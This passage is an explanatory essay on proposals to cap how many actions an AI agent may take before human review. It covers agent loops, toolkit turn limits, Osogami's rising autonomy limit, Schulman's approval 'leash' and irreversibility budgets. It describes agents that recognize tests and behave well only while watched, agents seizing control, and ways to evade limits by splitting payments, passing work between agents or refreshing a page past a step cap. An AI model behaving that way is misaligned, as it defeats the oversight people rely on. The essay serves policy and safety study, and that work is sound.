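# Legal limits on how many steps an AI agent may take without human review, and the objection that rivals would pull ahead

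## Agent loops, steps and human review

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, call other software or send messages. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent works towards a goal by picking an action, getting the result and picking another action, and it can continue for hours without anyone watching.

Some people think the law should set a step limit, a cap on how many actions an AI agent can take in a row before a human must review its work. The computer scientist Takayuki Osogami has proposed a legal limit of this kind. The usual objection is that developers who obeyed the limit would lose to developers who did not. Both the proposal and the objection depend on what counts as a step and what the human is supposed to do at the review, which are less obvious than they sound.

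### How the loop runs

A language model on its own produces only text. To make it act, a developer wraps it in a program that sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model's output can then include a tool call, which is a request to use one of those tools. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, which the model uses to produce its next output. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model gives an answer without a tool call.

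Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build agents on the company's Claude models, gives a short example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code works correctly.) The model first makes a tool call to run the tests, and the program runs them and returns three failures. The model then calls tools to read the faulty code and its tests, and the program returns the contents of both files. Next, the model calls tools to edit the code and rerun the tests, and all three pass. The model then writes one sentence telling the user that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because that response contains no tool call.

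Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. The model requested files based on which tests failed, and made changes based on what those files contained. Four passes are easy to follow afterward, but a larger job, such as reorganizing part of a program and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls that the developer cannot list before the run starts.

A developer can add code that runs after the model requests an action and before the program executes it. This code can change the action, block it or ask a person about it. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal in place of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The mechanism for human review therefore already exists and is easy to switch on, but people with the time and knowledge to use it are scarce.

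A step is one pass through the loop that ends in an action, usually one tool call. Counting passes and counting actions give the same total when each pass contains one action, but a pass can contain several. The small repair job took three passes with tool calls but five actions: a test run, two file reads, an edit and a second test run. Anthropic's toolkit counts passes, as does OpenAI's toolkit for developers. OpenAI's *Runner*, a page of technical reference, defines a turn as one call to the model, including any tool calls that result. A legislator could choose either unit but would have to specify which.

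### Step limits as an engineering setting

Engineers have limited how many steps agents can take since the first popular ones appeared. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop with web access and file storage, and it quickly became the top project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *On AutoGPT*, a post the blogger thezvi wrote at the time.

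By default, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* asked its user for permission at every action. Its instructions from that spring give the options: type "y" to authorize one command, "y -N" to authorize a series of N commands, or "n" to quit. A user who typed "y -50" had in effect set a limit of 50 steps before the next checkpoint, although nothing required the user to read anything before typing it again. A continuous mode removed the permission requests altogether. The developers recommended against using it and warned that the agent might "run forever" or do things the user would not normally allow. Later AutoGPT documentation repeats the warning next to an option called "continuous-limit", which sets how many times the agent runs in continuous mode.

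Current toolkits have similar settings, but their defaults differ widely. The default maximum in OpenAI's *Running agents* is 10 turns, which the company labels a "Safety limit". LangGraph, a toolkit from the company LangChain, stops a run after 25 "super-steps" unless the developer chooses another number. LangChain's *Graph API overview* defines a super-step as a round in which several parts of the agent may work in parallel. Anthropic offers caps on turns and on spending in dollars. Neither is set by default, though the company calls a budget a good default for agents in production.

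In these documents, "safety" mostly means safety for the person running the agent. One worry is that the agent will never finish. If a model keeps requesting the same failing command, it will produce no final answer, and without a cap the program will keep running the command. Thezvi reported in 2023 that AutoGPT tended to get distracted, confused or caught in a loop, and LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* states that the limit is meant to prevent infinite loops. The other worry is money, since somebody pays for the model call made on every pass. The data company Narrative gives both reasons in *Max Iterations Exceeded*, which describes the cap as a safety net against runaway loops and a ceiling on cost.

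An exchange among users of OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, shows how such a limit works in practice. In *Reason for the 99 steps limit?*, ETomberg391 asked why the agent kept stopping after 99 steps. The only reply said the limit was for safety, and advised anyone using a paid model to rethink the prompt and check their usage quota before continuing that sort of job. ETomberg391 had meanwhile got around the limit by refreshing the web page and continuing from there.

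A legal limit would differ from an engineering limit in who controls the number. A developer can change an engineering limit in one line of code, and LangChain's own example of the setting raises the maximum to 1,000. The deployer, meaning the company that runs the agent, can have good reasons to change the limit, because it pays for a runaway loop and is well placed to judge how long a normal job takes. But it has weaker reasons to keep the number low to protect other people from harm, which is the main argument for taking the choice away from it.

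The two kinds of limit also differ in what happens when an agent reaches them. On its main developer site, OpenAI lists turn limits as failures, along with tool errors, and requests for human approval as expected pauses, after which the run resumes from the same state. An engineering limit therefore usually ends the job. In the Python version of the toolkit, developers can replace the error message with a prepared apology, such as one saying that the agent could not finish within the turn limit and asking the user to narrow the request. A legal step limit would have to work like the approval pause. For example, the agent would stop at step 50, a person would review its work, and the agent would continue to step 51 if the person found no problems.

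Something also has to reset the count. In Anthropic's toolkit, if a user's message is waiting when the agent reaches its maximum, the program starts a new turn for that message and counts again from zero, even if no one has reviewed the work so far. That is sensible for a cap meant to catch endless loops, but it would be a loophole in a legal limit, where only a review could be allowed to restart the count.

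### Approving, checking and watching

"Human review" can mean at least three arrangements, and people who argue about step limits do not always have the same one in mind.

The strictest form of human review is approval of each action before it happens. The program shows the user an approval prompt (may the agent run this command?) and waits. AutoGPT worked this way by default. Most current tools require approval only for some actions. In one of Anthropic's permission modes, for example, the agent can edit files freely, but other commands are still subject to the developer's approval rules. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommends approval for decisions too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, such as a large, irreversible payment. It also names two weaknesses of approval. The user needs enough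 context to understand what the action will do, and a user who faces many prompts has less time to think about each one.

Review at checkpoints is looser. The agent works alone for a while, then stops until a human has reviewed the whole stretch. Shavit and colleagues suggest this as a guard against agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. The deployer can make the agent "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorizes it. A step limit is the same kind of rule, but the interval is measured in steps instead of minutes. The reviewer sees each action in the context of the others, which an approval prompt often fails to provide, but only after the action has happened. Shavit and colleagues address the same problem when they discuss logs of an agent's activity. They write that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

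A checkpoint can also come before the agent carries out its plan. Anthropic's toolkit has a planning mode in which the agent explores and proposes changes without editing the user's source files, so that a person can judge the plan first. But a reviewer who approves a plan has not approved every action that follows, because the model will go on choosing actions in response to results that nobody has seen yet.

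The loosest arrangement is to let the agent run while a human watches and can interrupt. GitHub's command-line coding agent has an "autopilot" mode, which continues until the task is done, a problem blocks it, the user presses Ctrl+C, or it reaches a maximum number of continuations if the user has set one. In this arrangement the agent carries on if the human does nothing, whereas at an approval prompt or a checkpoint it stays stopped until the human responds.

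Interrupting an agent can also leave a task half done. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is switched off after sending two of the invitations for a five-person meeting. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. A checkpoint after a fixed number of steps can cause a milder version of the same problem, because step 50, for example, may fall in the middle of a task.

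### A job of 2,000 steps

Suppose a company uses an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new system. The agent reads records, converts them to the new format, writes them and checks the result. The job takes 2,000 steps of five seconds each, or about 2.8 hours of machine time.

If the company approves every action, someone has to answer 2,000 prompts. If it only watches, there are no scheduled stops, but someone has to pay attention for 2.8 hours to a process that acts every five seconds. A step limit falls between these, dividing the task into stretches with a review between them. There is one fewer review than there are stretches, because the agent has finished after the last one.

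| Step limit | Reviews on the way | Machine time between reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 199 | 50 seconds |
| 50 | 39 | about 4 minutes |
| 500 | 3 | about 42 minutes |

Suppose that at step 301 the agent starts to swap the day and the month in customers' dates of birth. With a limit of 10, the next review comes after step 310, when 10 steps contain the fault. With a limit of 50 it comes after step 350, and with a limit of 500 it comes after step 500, when 200 steps contain the fault. A low limit contains the damage much better, but only if the reviewer notices the swapped dates, which is a lot to expect of someone on the thirty-first of 199 reviews. If the agent has also been deleting the old records, even the review after step 310 comes too late to save some of them, unless the company kept a copy.

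The figures exclude the time each review takes and the time the agent spends waiting for a reviewer. The race objection is that these delays would make a company finish later and pay more than a rival that need not stop for reviews, so customers, investment and eventually the technical lead would go to the rival. The same would happen between countries, and a country that imposed a limit would lose its influence over the most capable agents without making them any safer.

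Whether that is right, and whether a limit would be worth having if it is wrong, depends on several questions of fact. Does risk grow with the number of steps, or with the kind of action an agent takes? Do human reviewers catch the harmful actions they are shown? Can anyone count steps reliably enough to enforce a limit, and what would compliance cost? Would rivals not subject to the limit overtake the firms it covers?

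## The case for a legal limit on consecutive steps

The fullest argument for a legal step limit is *Position* (Osogami, 2025), by a researcher at IBM's laboratory in Tokyo. It proposes that regulators judge AI agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. In the simplest version of the rule, an agent may act alone for at most one step more than the longest run that experience has shown to be very safe.

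He fears human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, which are far worse than the botched database job. He worries that agents much better than people at long-term planning may take control away from humans because that is the surest way to reach their goals.

Osogami thinks the risk from single actions is manageable because developers can spot the inherently dangerous ones and leave them out. The agent then has only ordinary actions, such as writing a document, searching the web or calling an outside tool, and taking a few of these in a row is not much riskier than taking one. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions are safe when a capable planner has chosen them to serve a single goal. Osogami wants the law to prohibit such sequences until there is evidence about their safety.

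### Why count actions

Governments have often used training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, as a numerical measure of AI risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required companies to report models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it.

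Osogami objects that much of an agent's ability now comes from inference, the computation it does while in use. A developer can have a finished model search through many possible plans before it acts, without adding to the computation used in training. An agent could also work out a plan slowly, learn to carry it out without thinking, and then use its slow reasoning on something harder. New training methods can also produce the same ability with less computation.

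Osogami also rejects limiting inference compute instead. Similar reasoning can take very different amounts of compute on different models, since developers design some of them to reason with less. It is also unclear where one run ends if an agent stores its results and reuses them later, or keeps learning as it works. When several agents reach a decision together, sometimes by chance, no single agent's total measures the computation behind it. Osogami would still keep training compute as one part of a wider set of rules.

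Actions are easier to identify. An agent has to act to change anything outside itself, however it arrived at its plan. The developer wrote the list of possible actions, and the program that runs the agent loop handles each one as it happens.

Earlier research on safe AI mostly marked certain states of the world as unsafe, or certain actions as unsafe in certain states. For example, a robot may drive forward except at the top of the stairs. That works in a small simulated world where a program can read the whole state. But Osogami points out that nobody knows which features of the real world would show that a global catastrophe was close, and that nobody could monitor everything. His test therefore doesn't depend on the current state. A sequence of actions passes if it would be safe from any state the world might normally have been in without the agent.

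He admits that this may look overly conservative. Restarting a server is harmless on most days but could be a disaster while a hospital is relying on it. His partial defence is that in some mathematical models the starting point stops mattering after enough steps, like the original order of a deck of cards after enough shuffles. He concedes that the real world rarely behaves this way and calls his approach a practical compromise. The defence is also weakest for short sequences, where the rule most depends on it, because the starting point still matters a lot.

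### How the limit would rise

Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions are strongly acceptable, sequences of T actions count as acceptable, and agents may take up to T actions in a row on their own.

If regulators are satisfied that all sequences of 19 actions are strongly acceptable, agents may take 20. If regulators then monitor the agents for long enough without seeing signs of trouble, they can move 20-action sequences from acceptable to strongly acceptable, and the limit becomes 21. An appendix to the paper describes this process. Osogami suggests that the whole community could do this jointly, which would presumably let firms pool their records. He compares it to safe exploration, in which a machine that learns by trial and error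 starts with a small set of trusted moves and gradually extends it.

An agent that reaches the limit before finishing its job can consult a human and carry on under careful supervision.

The idea behind the rule is that small changes to a sequence make only small changes to its danger. Another appendix puts this mathematically. Let g(z) be the danger of a sequence z, which nobody knows exactly, and call z acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. Let d(z, z′) be some measure of the distance between two sequences. The assumption is that danger never changes by more than the distance:

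|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

If a sequence is safe by a margin of ε, so that g(z) ≤ −ε, then every sequence within distance ε of it must be acceptable. To turn this into a regulation, a government would have to choose which sequences to trust at the start, how to measure distance, and how large ε should be. In one of Osogami's examples, the trusted set contains all sequences of up to 1,000 actions, the distance is the difference in length, and ε is 1, which gives a limit of 1,001 actions.

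Osogami's scheme also applies to compute thresholds. If models trained with up to 10²⁴ operations have proved very safe, then models trained with up to 10²⁵, ten times as many, are acceptable. Raising a step limit by one each time would be far slower. Going from 50 steps to the 2,000 of the database job would take 1,950 increases, or more than 37 years at one a week. If regulators doubled the limit after each clean period, six increases would be enough. The scheme allows doubling, but doubling requires a much stronger assumption about how little the danger can change.

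He writes that his approach will inevitably slow the growth of autonomous capabilities, and adds, "This is our intention." People act slowly and on a small scale, so they can often correct their mistakes before they escalate, although he notes exceptions such as world wars. Agents are much faster and can act on a much larger scale.

### What a regulator would see

Someone has to decide which actions count towards the limit. An agent may produce thousands of words of reasoning between two tool calls, and Osogami sees little point in counting each word. He proposes a "designated subspace", a list of the actions that count. It could include calls to outside software and interactions with people or machines, and leave out anything with a negligible effect on the outside world.

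Under one version of the scheme, a developer or deployer would submit three things to a regulator, which would then decide whether to allow the agent. The first is a description of everything the agent may do on its own, called the action space. The second is the step limit, called the autonomy limit, with an explanation of how the developer counts actions. The third is safety evidence from shorter sequences of actions, such as past performance and test results.

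For the database agent, the action space might consist of reading, converting, writing and checking records. The company might propose a limit of 500 and count only the writes, since the other actions change nothing that matters. Its evidence would be logs of earlier jobs with up to 499 writes. But if every record takes four steps, a job of 2,000 steps contains 500 writes, and the agent could finish it without stopping. So the choice of which actions count can matter as much as the number. Osogami argues that developers have an incentive to define both in ways that let agents do useful work. But they have just as much incentive to define them loosely, and the regulator would have to notice when they did.

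The action space could be an even bigger obstacle. Osogami considers an agent unfit for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure each action is safe. Many coding agents can run any command the model writes, which covers nearly everything a computer can do. Read strictly, his condition would rule those agents out whatever the step limit.

He expects different kinds of agents to have different limits. An agent that controls physical devices would have its own action space and limit, separate from those for an agent that mostly produces text and images. When several agents work together, he would count their actions jointly.

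### How many clean runs are enough

The rule calls for evidence about all sequences of a given length, and there are far too many to test. An agent with 50 possible actions has 50²⁰ different sequences of 20 steps, or about 9.5 × 10³³. A laboratory that tested a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. The real number of sequences is even larger, because this count treats "send an email" as a single action, whatever the email contains.

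Testers can therefore only take samples. Sampling can still be informative, because agents do not choose actions at random and would never produce most of those sequences. Testers could run the agent on realistic tasks and count the disasters. If there are none in n runs, the rule of three puts the true rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. If each run has a probability p of disaster, the chance of n clean runs is (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Showing with that confidence that fewer than one run in a million ends in disaster therefore takes about three million clean runs.

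At five seconds a step, a run of 20 steps takes 100 seconds, so 10,000 copies of the agent could finish three million runs in a little over eight hours. Checking the results is harder. A person who spent one minute on each run would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, before the limit could rise by one step. Software could do much of the checking, and some disasters would be obvious, but a leaked password or a missing backup might go unnoticed for months.

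For ordinary harms, this kind of evidence could be very useful to a regulator. A company that had completed three million migrations without losing a customer's data would have a good case for a higher limit. But a new model might behave differently, so a careful regulator would want at least some of the runs repeated whenever the company switched models.

The method does not work for the catastrophes that Osogami is writing about. A rate of one in a million is much too high, because it would allow a thousand catastrophes a year if agents around the world completed a billion runs a year. Nobody can responsibly run the test, either, when the disaster is human extinction. Three million runs without a disaster are convincing only because, if the true rate were one in a million, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one.

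Osogami knows that testing for existential risk in the real world is dangerous. He also considers judging an agent by how closely its average behaviour matches a trusted agent's, but doubts that averages suit extremely rare and extremely harmful events. The same doubt applies to a sample of runs, however large. His rule could be based on good evidence about common failures, but would rely mostly on judgement for the rarest and worst ones.

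### Whether one more step is a small change

Even perfect evidence about 19 steps supports conclusions about 20 only if the two sequences are similar in the relevant way. Osogami mentions several ways to compare sequences, including dynamic time warping, which can match the same events when they happen at different speeds. He favours the difference in length because it is simple and regulators could apply it to any agent.

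Combined with his mathematical assumption, however, that choice implies that all sequences of 20 actions are equally dangerous. Any two of them have the same length, so the distance between them is zero, and under his assumption danger cannot change by more than the distance. Twenty web searches would then carry the same risk as 19 web searches and a large payment, which is plainly false. A more charitable reading is that the most dangerous sequence of 20 actions is only slightly worse than the most dangerous sequence of 19. That may often be true, but sampling is a poor way to check it because a sample is likely to miss rare worst cases.

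Comparing the actions themselves would help, but not enough. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a financial analyst agent that queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. What the agent retrieves earlier becomes context for what it writes later. If the query returns a client's confidential holdings, the email may leak them, even though the agent has taken the same four kinds of action as in a run without a leak.

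Osogami's argument depends on two key assumptions. The first is that a single action taken from a strongly acceptable state does not cause a catastrophe. The second is that a sequence of N−1 actions is strongly acceptable and leaves the world in such a state. If both hold, N actions are also safe. Osogami acknowledges that the assumptions fail for some action spaces, such as one that includes launching a nuclear weapon, and that only empirical studies can show whether they hold.

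It is hard to see how such studies would work. Suppose agents have taken 19 steps millions of times and nothing bad has happened. That shows that 19 steps did no harm, but the rule also requires that no possible twentieth action would have been catastrophic. To find out, someone would have to try those actions, which means going past the limit, or inspect the state in which the agent left the world, which Osogami wanted to avoid. This seems to be the most serious gap in his argument.

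The rule still makes sense as a precaution. If agents become dangerous beyond a certain number of steps, raising the limit slowly means people will discover this when runs are only slightly longer than those with a good record. The harm is then more likely to be small enough to learn from. But this works only if small disasters tend to come before large ones. Raising the limit slowly does not help if an agent can do no damage in 400 steps but irreversible damage in 401.

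### Agents that behave well only while tested

Osogami also warns that an advanced agent may recognize a test and behave harmlessly until it is in real use. An agent could also behave well until a particular date, or cause harm only when its supervisors are not paying attention.

If regulators knew that every sequence of 19 actions was safe, even a deceptive agent that waited until after the tests and chose the worst sequence available could do no serious harm. This is an attraction of regulating sequences of actions regardless of who built the agent or how. But regulators only have evidence from samples, and the agent being tested largely determines which sequences are in them. If the agent can tell it is being tested, three million clean runs only show how it behaves in tests. Another three million would not fix this, and could do harm by leading regulators to raise the limit.

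One response is to make tests more realistic. Shavit and colleagues recommend testing agents from start to finish in conditions as close as possible to actual use, because an agent may do each part of a job reliably and still fail to chain the parts together. Realistic tests should also be harder for an agent to recognize, but they are more dangerous when the risk being tested is catastrophic.

A step limit gives some protection even if the agent has fooled its testers, because the limit also applies after deployment. In that case the safety evidence from testing would not help, and protection would depend on the reviewer.

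Another response, proposed by Boddy and Joseph (2025) in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, is to measure how "agentic" a system is from its internal activity. They would train simple detectors for three traits: how rigidly the system sticks to its preferences, how readily it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Regulators could then set different limits for different industries and a ceiling for all agents. They expect internal readings to be harder for a deceptive agent to fake than its outputs, but they present no experiments and say the idea needs testing across different kinds of agents. A regulator would also need access to the model's internals, whereas a step count needs only a trustworthy log.

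### Stricter bans and simpler cutoffs

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would go further than a step limit. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

Gordon Worley reaches a similar view in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* through control theory, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Worley contrasts open-loop systems, which carry out a plan whatever the results, with closed-loop systems, which adjust to the results. A heater on a timer is open-loop, and a heater with a thermostat is closed-loop. An open-loop AI cannot make itself better at reaching its goal, so a person has to improve it and can first consider whether the improvement is a good idea. Worley would restrict closed-loop AI, probably with a moratorium on autonomous systems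 that have no human in the loop, and especially on AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs.

The agent loop is closed in this sense, so Worley's rule would forbid it. A step limit is a milder version of that rule because it only interrupts the loop.

Worley concedes five weaknesses, and most of them affect step limits too:

- No system is truly open-loop, because its actions change the world from which its inputs come.
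- Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together. Similarly, two agents might each stay under a step limit by handing a job back and forth.
- A system can be open-loop at one level and closed-loop at another. A language model may never change its trained parameters and still adjust its behaviour through what is in its memory.
- A closed-loop AI can pass for an open-loop one until it is too late to control it, which is the problem of deceptive tests again.
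- People will keep improving open-loop AIs, which can become dangerous that way.

Worley still guesses that a moratorium "perhaps makes us 20% safer", but gives no calculation. One commenter objected that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that driverless cars and advanced heating systems work on the same principle. A limit that applies only to agents built on language models would avoid most of that problem. Another commenter called the proposal a "non-starter" because its safety comes from crippling what AI can do. Worley replied that most AI safety policies work this way, and that governments might choose to reduce capabilities to be marginally safer.

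In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast episode recorded about five months before Osogami's paper, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain borrowed the idea of a step count from the internet's design. Each packet of data has a "time to live", a maximum number of hops between machines, and is discarded when it reaches that limit so that lost packets do not circulate forever. Zittrain suggested that agents should likewise stop after a certain number of steps until a human restarts them. Some kinds of agents could have more steps than others, and each could carry a label with its number, so that an agent with a million steps would attract suspicion.

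Zittrain's main worry here is abandoned agents. Someone might pay for years of computing in advance, start an agent and then lose interest, or spend $500 on an agent that keeps harassing an enemy online long after the grudge is forgotten. A step limit suits this problem well, and the argument for it doesn't depend on Osogami's reasoning about similar sequences. The human also has much less to do, since they only have to be there and still want the agent to run.

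Financial law already has a roughly similar rule. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires investment firms to count how many times an automated trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The UK kept this requirement after leaving the EU. The rule counts repetitions of one strategy, not a varied series of actions, and does not specify what the member of staff has to check.

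The firm also chooses the number, which makes the rule weaker than a limit set by a regulator. None of these proposals includes a recommended number. Osogami uses 1,000 only as an illustration, and neither Zittrain nor Shavit and colleagues give one. Compliance with the trading rules has been uneven. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS reports that a 2022 review found that firms' practices on such controls often differed and were not always robust. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, has since issued a briefing to make supervision more consistent.

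Besides its count-based limit, the same article of the regulation requires firms to block orders that are unusually large or fall outside set price limits, so they can stop a single bad trade before the system has repeated anything.

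## The case for limiting consequential actions instead of counting steps

A web search and a million-dollar payment each take one step, so a step limit treats them alike. In a short talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that developers put capable AI systems on a "leash". The AI would need a human's approval before any consequential action, but could take as many steps as it needed in between.

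Osogami fears that agents will seize control. Schulman considers what happens if developers prevent that and the most powerful AIs basically do what people intend. He expects AIs to eventually outperform humans at nearly every job, and he expects that companies run by AIs could operate much faster than those run by people. Owners would then have strong reasons to hand more and more decisions to AIs, and armies and governments might do the same. A legal limit on what AI agents may do without human review would keep the important decisions with people.

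### How the leash would work

To approve an action, the human would have to understand why the AI proposes it and what its advantages and disadvantages are, not just click "OK". Schulman says the AI might have to teach the person the relevant background and even quiz them. Before deleting old customer records, for example, the database agent might explain that nobody can restore them, then ask the person which records have no other copy.

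Someone would have to define "consequential". Schulman's examples are a transaction above a certain value and a decision that significantly affects a person, such as firing them. He thinks developers could start limiting such actions now, because doing so would already help with security. An assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another site is harder to exploit through phishing.

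Schulman admits that "leash" is a slight misnomer, because the model would have to recognize consequential actions and stop itself. A confused model might miss such an action, and a deceptive one might recognize it and proceed anyway. The program that runs the agent loop could stop the agent instead, since it handles every tool call, but it might not be able to detect which calls are consequential, because an email that fires someone looks much like any other email.

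The quiz has a similar problem because the AI chooses what to teach, so a person could pass by repeating the AI's mistaken account. This matters even if reviewers are generally good at catching dangerous actions, which is in doubt.

Schulman calls his idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". He expects a lot of pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down. He worries most that regulators would stretch the rule to stop AIs from doing things they should be able to do. He says New York's subways still have conductors because their union lobbied for it, and he can imagine similar pressure in every job category. Accountants might argue that every tax return is consequential and needs an accountant's approval. Much of the benefit of AI would then disappear.

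A step limit is less exposed to this kind of lobbying because it doesn't name any jobs. But Osogami expects different kinds of agents to have different limits, and each limit would give somebody a reason to lobby.

### A budget for effects that are hard to undo

Under Schulman's rule, an action is either consequential or it is not. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a paper on military AI agents, uses a sliding scale. Each tool call gets a score from 0, for an action that is easy to undo, to 1, for one that is completely irreversible. The program adds up the scores as the agent works:

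I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

Here ι(a) is the score of action a, and I(t) is the total after t actions. When the total reaches a set amount, called the irreversibility budget, the agent pauses until a human renews its authority. In the military version, a commander sets the budget. The agent must also present its planned tool calls and an estimate of how much of the budget they will use.

Sahoo adds up the scores because a series of minor tool calls can do something irreversible even if someone authorized each one. Asking only about large actions would miss this.

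The database job of 2,000 steps might have these scores:

| Kind of action | Number | Score for each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, converting and checking records, or writing new ones that staff can delete | 1,950 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing settings that staff could restore with some work | 45 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Deleting a batch of old records that has no backup | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Whole job | 2,000 | | 9.5 |

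With a budget of 3 and a running total that resets to zero after each review, the agent would pause two or three times. The number depends on the order of the actions, because a deletion can take the total well past 3 and the reset erases the excess. A limit of 50 steps would require 39 reviews of the same job. With the same reviewing hours, the company could spend at least 13 times as long on each review under the budget.

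The budget can also cover a group. In Sahoo's invented example of a surveillance mission, eight drones have a budget of 5 each but a shared limit of 25. If they all use their budgets at the same rate, the group reaches its limit when each drone has used just over 3. Two agents therefore couldn't avoid review by handing a job back and forth, provided someone knows they belong to the same group.

Sahoo's framework also lets an agent do useful work while it waits for review. An agent that misses a scheduled check with its operator can continue, but only with reversible actions. The database agent could keep reading and converting records while a reviewer decided about the deletions, whereas an agent at its step limit would have to stop.

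However, the details of such a scheme can make it much stricter than it looks. Sahoo combines the remaining budget with five other measures into a control score, which equals the lowest of the six. When the score is below 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions. A drone that has used 40% of its budget is at 0.6 on that measure, so a drone with a budget of 5 faces this restriction after using about 2. A legislator who copied only the budget of 5 would be adopting a much looser rule than Sahoo's.

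### Ceilings on single actions

With a budget of 3, an agent can make three deletions scored 1 each before it pauses for review. If the first was a mistake, the review comes too late. A per-action ceiling addresses this by requiring approval before any action above a certain score. In the database job, a ceiling of 0.5 would require five approvals, one before each deletion.

The EU's block on unusually large trading orders is one such ceiling. Payments are also easier to score because their size is obvious.

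An agent can stay under a per-action ceiling by taking many small actions. If payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent can move $999,900 without approval by making 100 payments of $9,999. It could do this without trying to evade the rule, for instance by paying many false invoices that each look ordinary. A ceiling therefore also needs an aggregate limit, such as a maximum total per day.

Financial markets show why even that may be too narrow. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that the usual trading rules restrict what a system may do but do not show whether its way of choosing trades has drifted since the firm validated it. They also point out that automated systems can together destabilize a market even when each behaves as designed. One of their examples is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading strategies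 interacted under stress. In their simulation on synthetic data, crowding into similar trades raised the risk that traders' losses would coincide (a joint drawdown) from 39.2% to 79.3%.

No limit inside one firm, whether on single actions, daily totals or steps, would catch the combined effect across firms. Only someone who can see the whole market could limit that effect.

### How many actions would need approval

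In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, a typical job of 2,000 steps would include about 16 irreversible calls.

Limiting consequential actions would require fewer reviews than counting steps. About 8,000 of every million tool calls that agents make are irreversible. Approving them at one minute each would take 133 hours, roughly a day's work for 17 people. A limit of 50 steps would require about 20,000 reviews for the same million calls, and each review would cover 50 actions instead of one.

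Someone still has to identify the 8,000 irreversible actions, though. Suppose software sorts both reversible and irreversible actions correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 7,920 of the irreversible actions and miss 80, which would go ahead without approval. It would also flag 9,920 of the 992,000 reversible actions by mistake. Reviewers would get 17,840 prompts, more than half of them false alarms. That is not far below the 20,000 reviews under the step limit, although each would still be quicker. The saving therefore depends on very accurate sorting.

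Agents also vary widely around the average. One that searches scientific papers may take no irreversible actions all day, while one that answers customers' emails takes one every time it sends a reply.

Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't determine how consequential it is. An email confirming a lunch can't be unsent, but it hardly matters. A wrong price on a shop's website takes seconds to correct, yet it can lose the shop a lot of money before anyone notices. A rule like Schulman's would not require approval for the email and might require it for the price, so it could lead to more or fewer approvals than the 0.8% figure suggests.

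### Agency ceilings and autonomy certificates

A regulator could also limit the agent's general tendencies. Boddy and Joseph propose detectors that would measure an agent's "agency" from its internal activity and would also serve as controls. Once a detector has found the pattern linked to a trait such as persistence, it could strengthen or weaken that pattern as the model runs. Boddy and Joseph also propose a ceiling on agency, above which developers could not build or deploy an agent, and compare it to emission standards and limits on nuclear material. They suggest that insurers could charge more for agents with high readings.

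Reducing an agent's "independent operation", their term for how readily it proceeds without asking, might produce something like Schulman's leash. But making an agent more cautious doesn't limit the damage from a mistake. A cautious agent with access to a bank's payment system can do far more harm than a less cautious one that can only use a calculator.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy. Agency is an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends on its tools. Autonomy is how far its developer designed it to work without the user. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An independent body could certify how a given agent behaves, so that other developers and agents would know. Schulman's leash would presumably make the human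 an approver.

A certificate could help a company avoid buying an agent that never asks for approval. But it describes the agent's behaviour without restricting it, unless a law sets the level required for each type of work. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI, so a certificate showing that an agent seeks user approval would not guarantee that a human gives it.

### What US lawmakers have proposed

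Members of Congress have proposed several controls on AI agents since July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July, is the most detailed. It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a shutdown. The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for a violation and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

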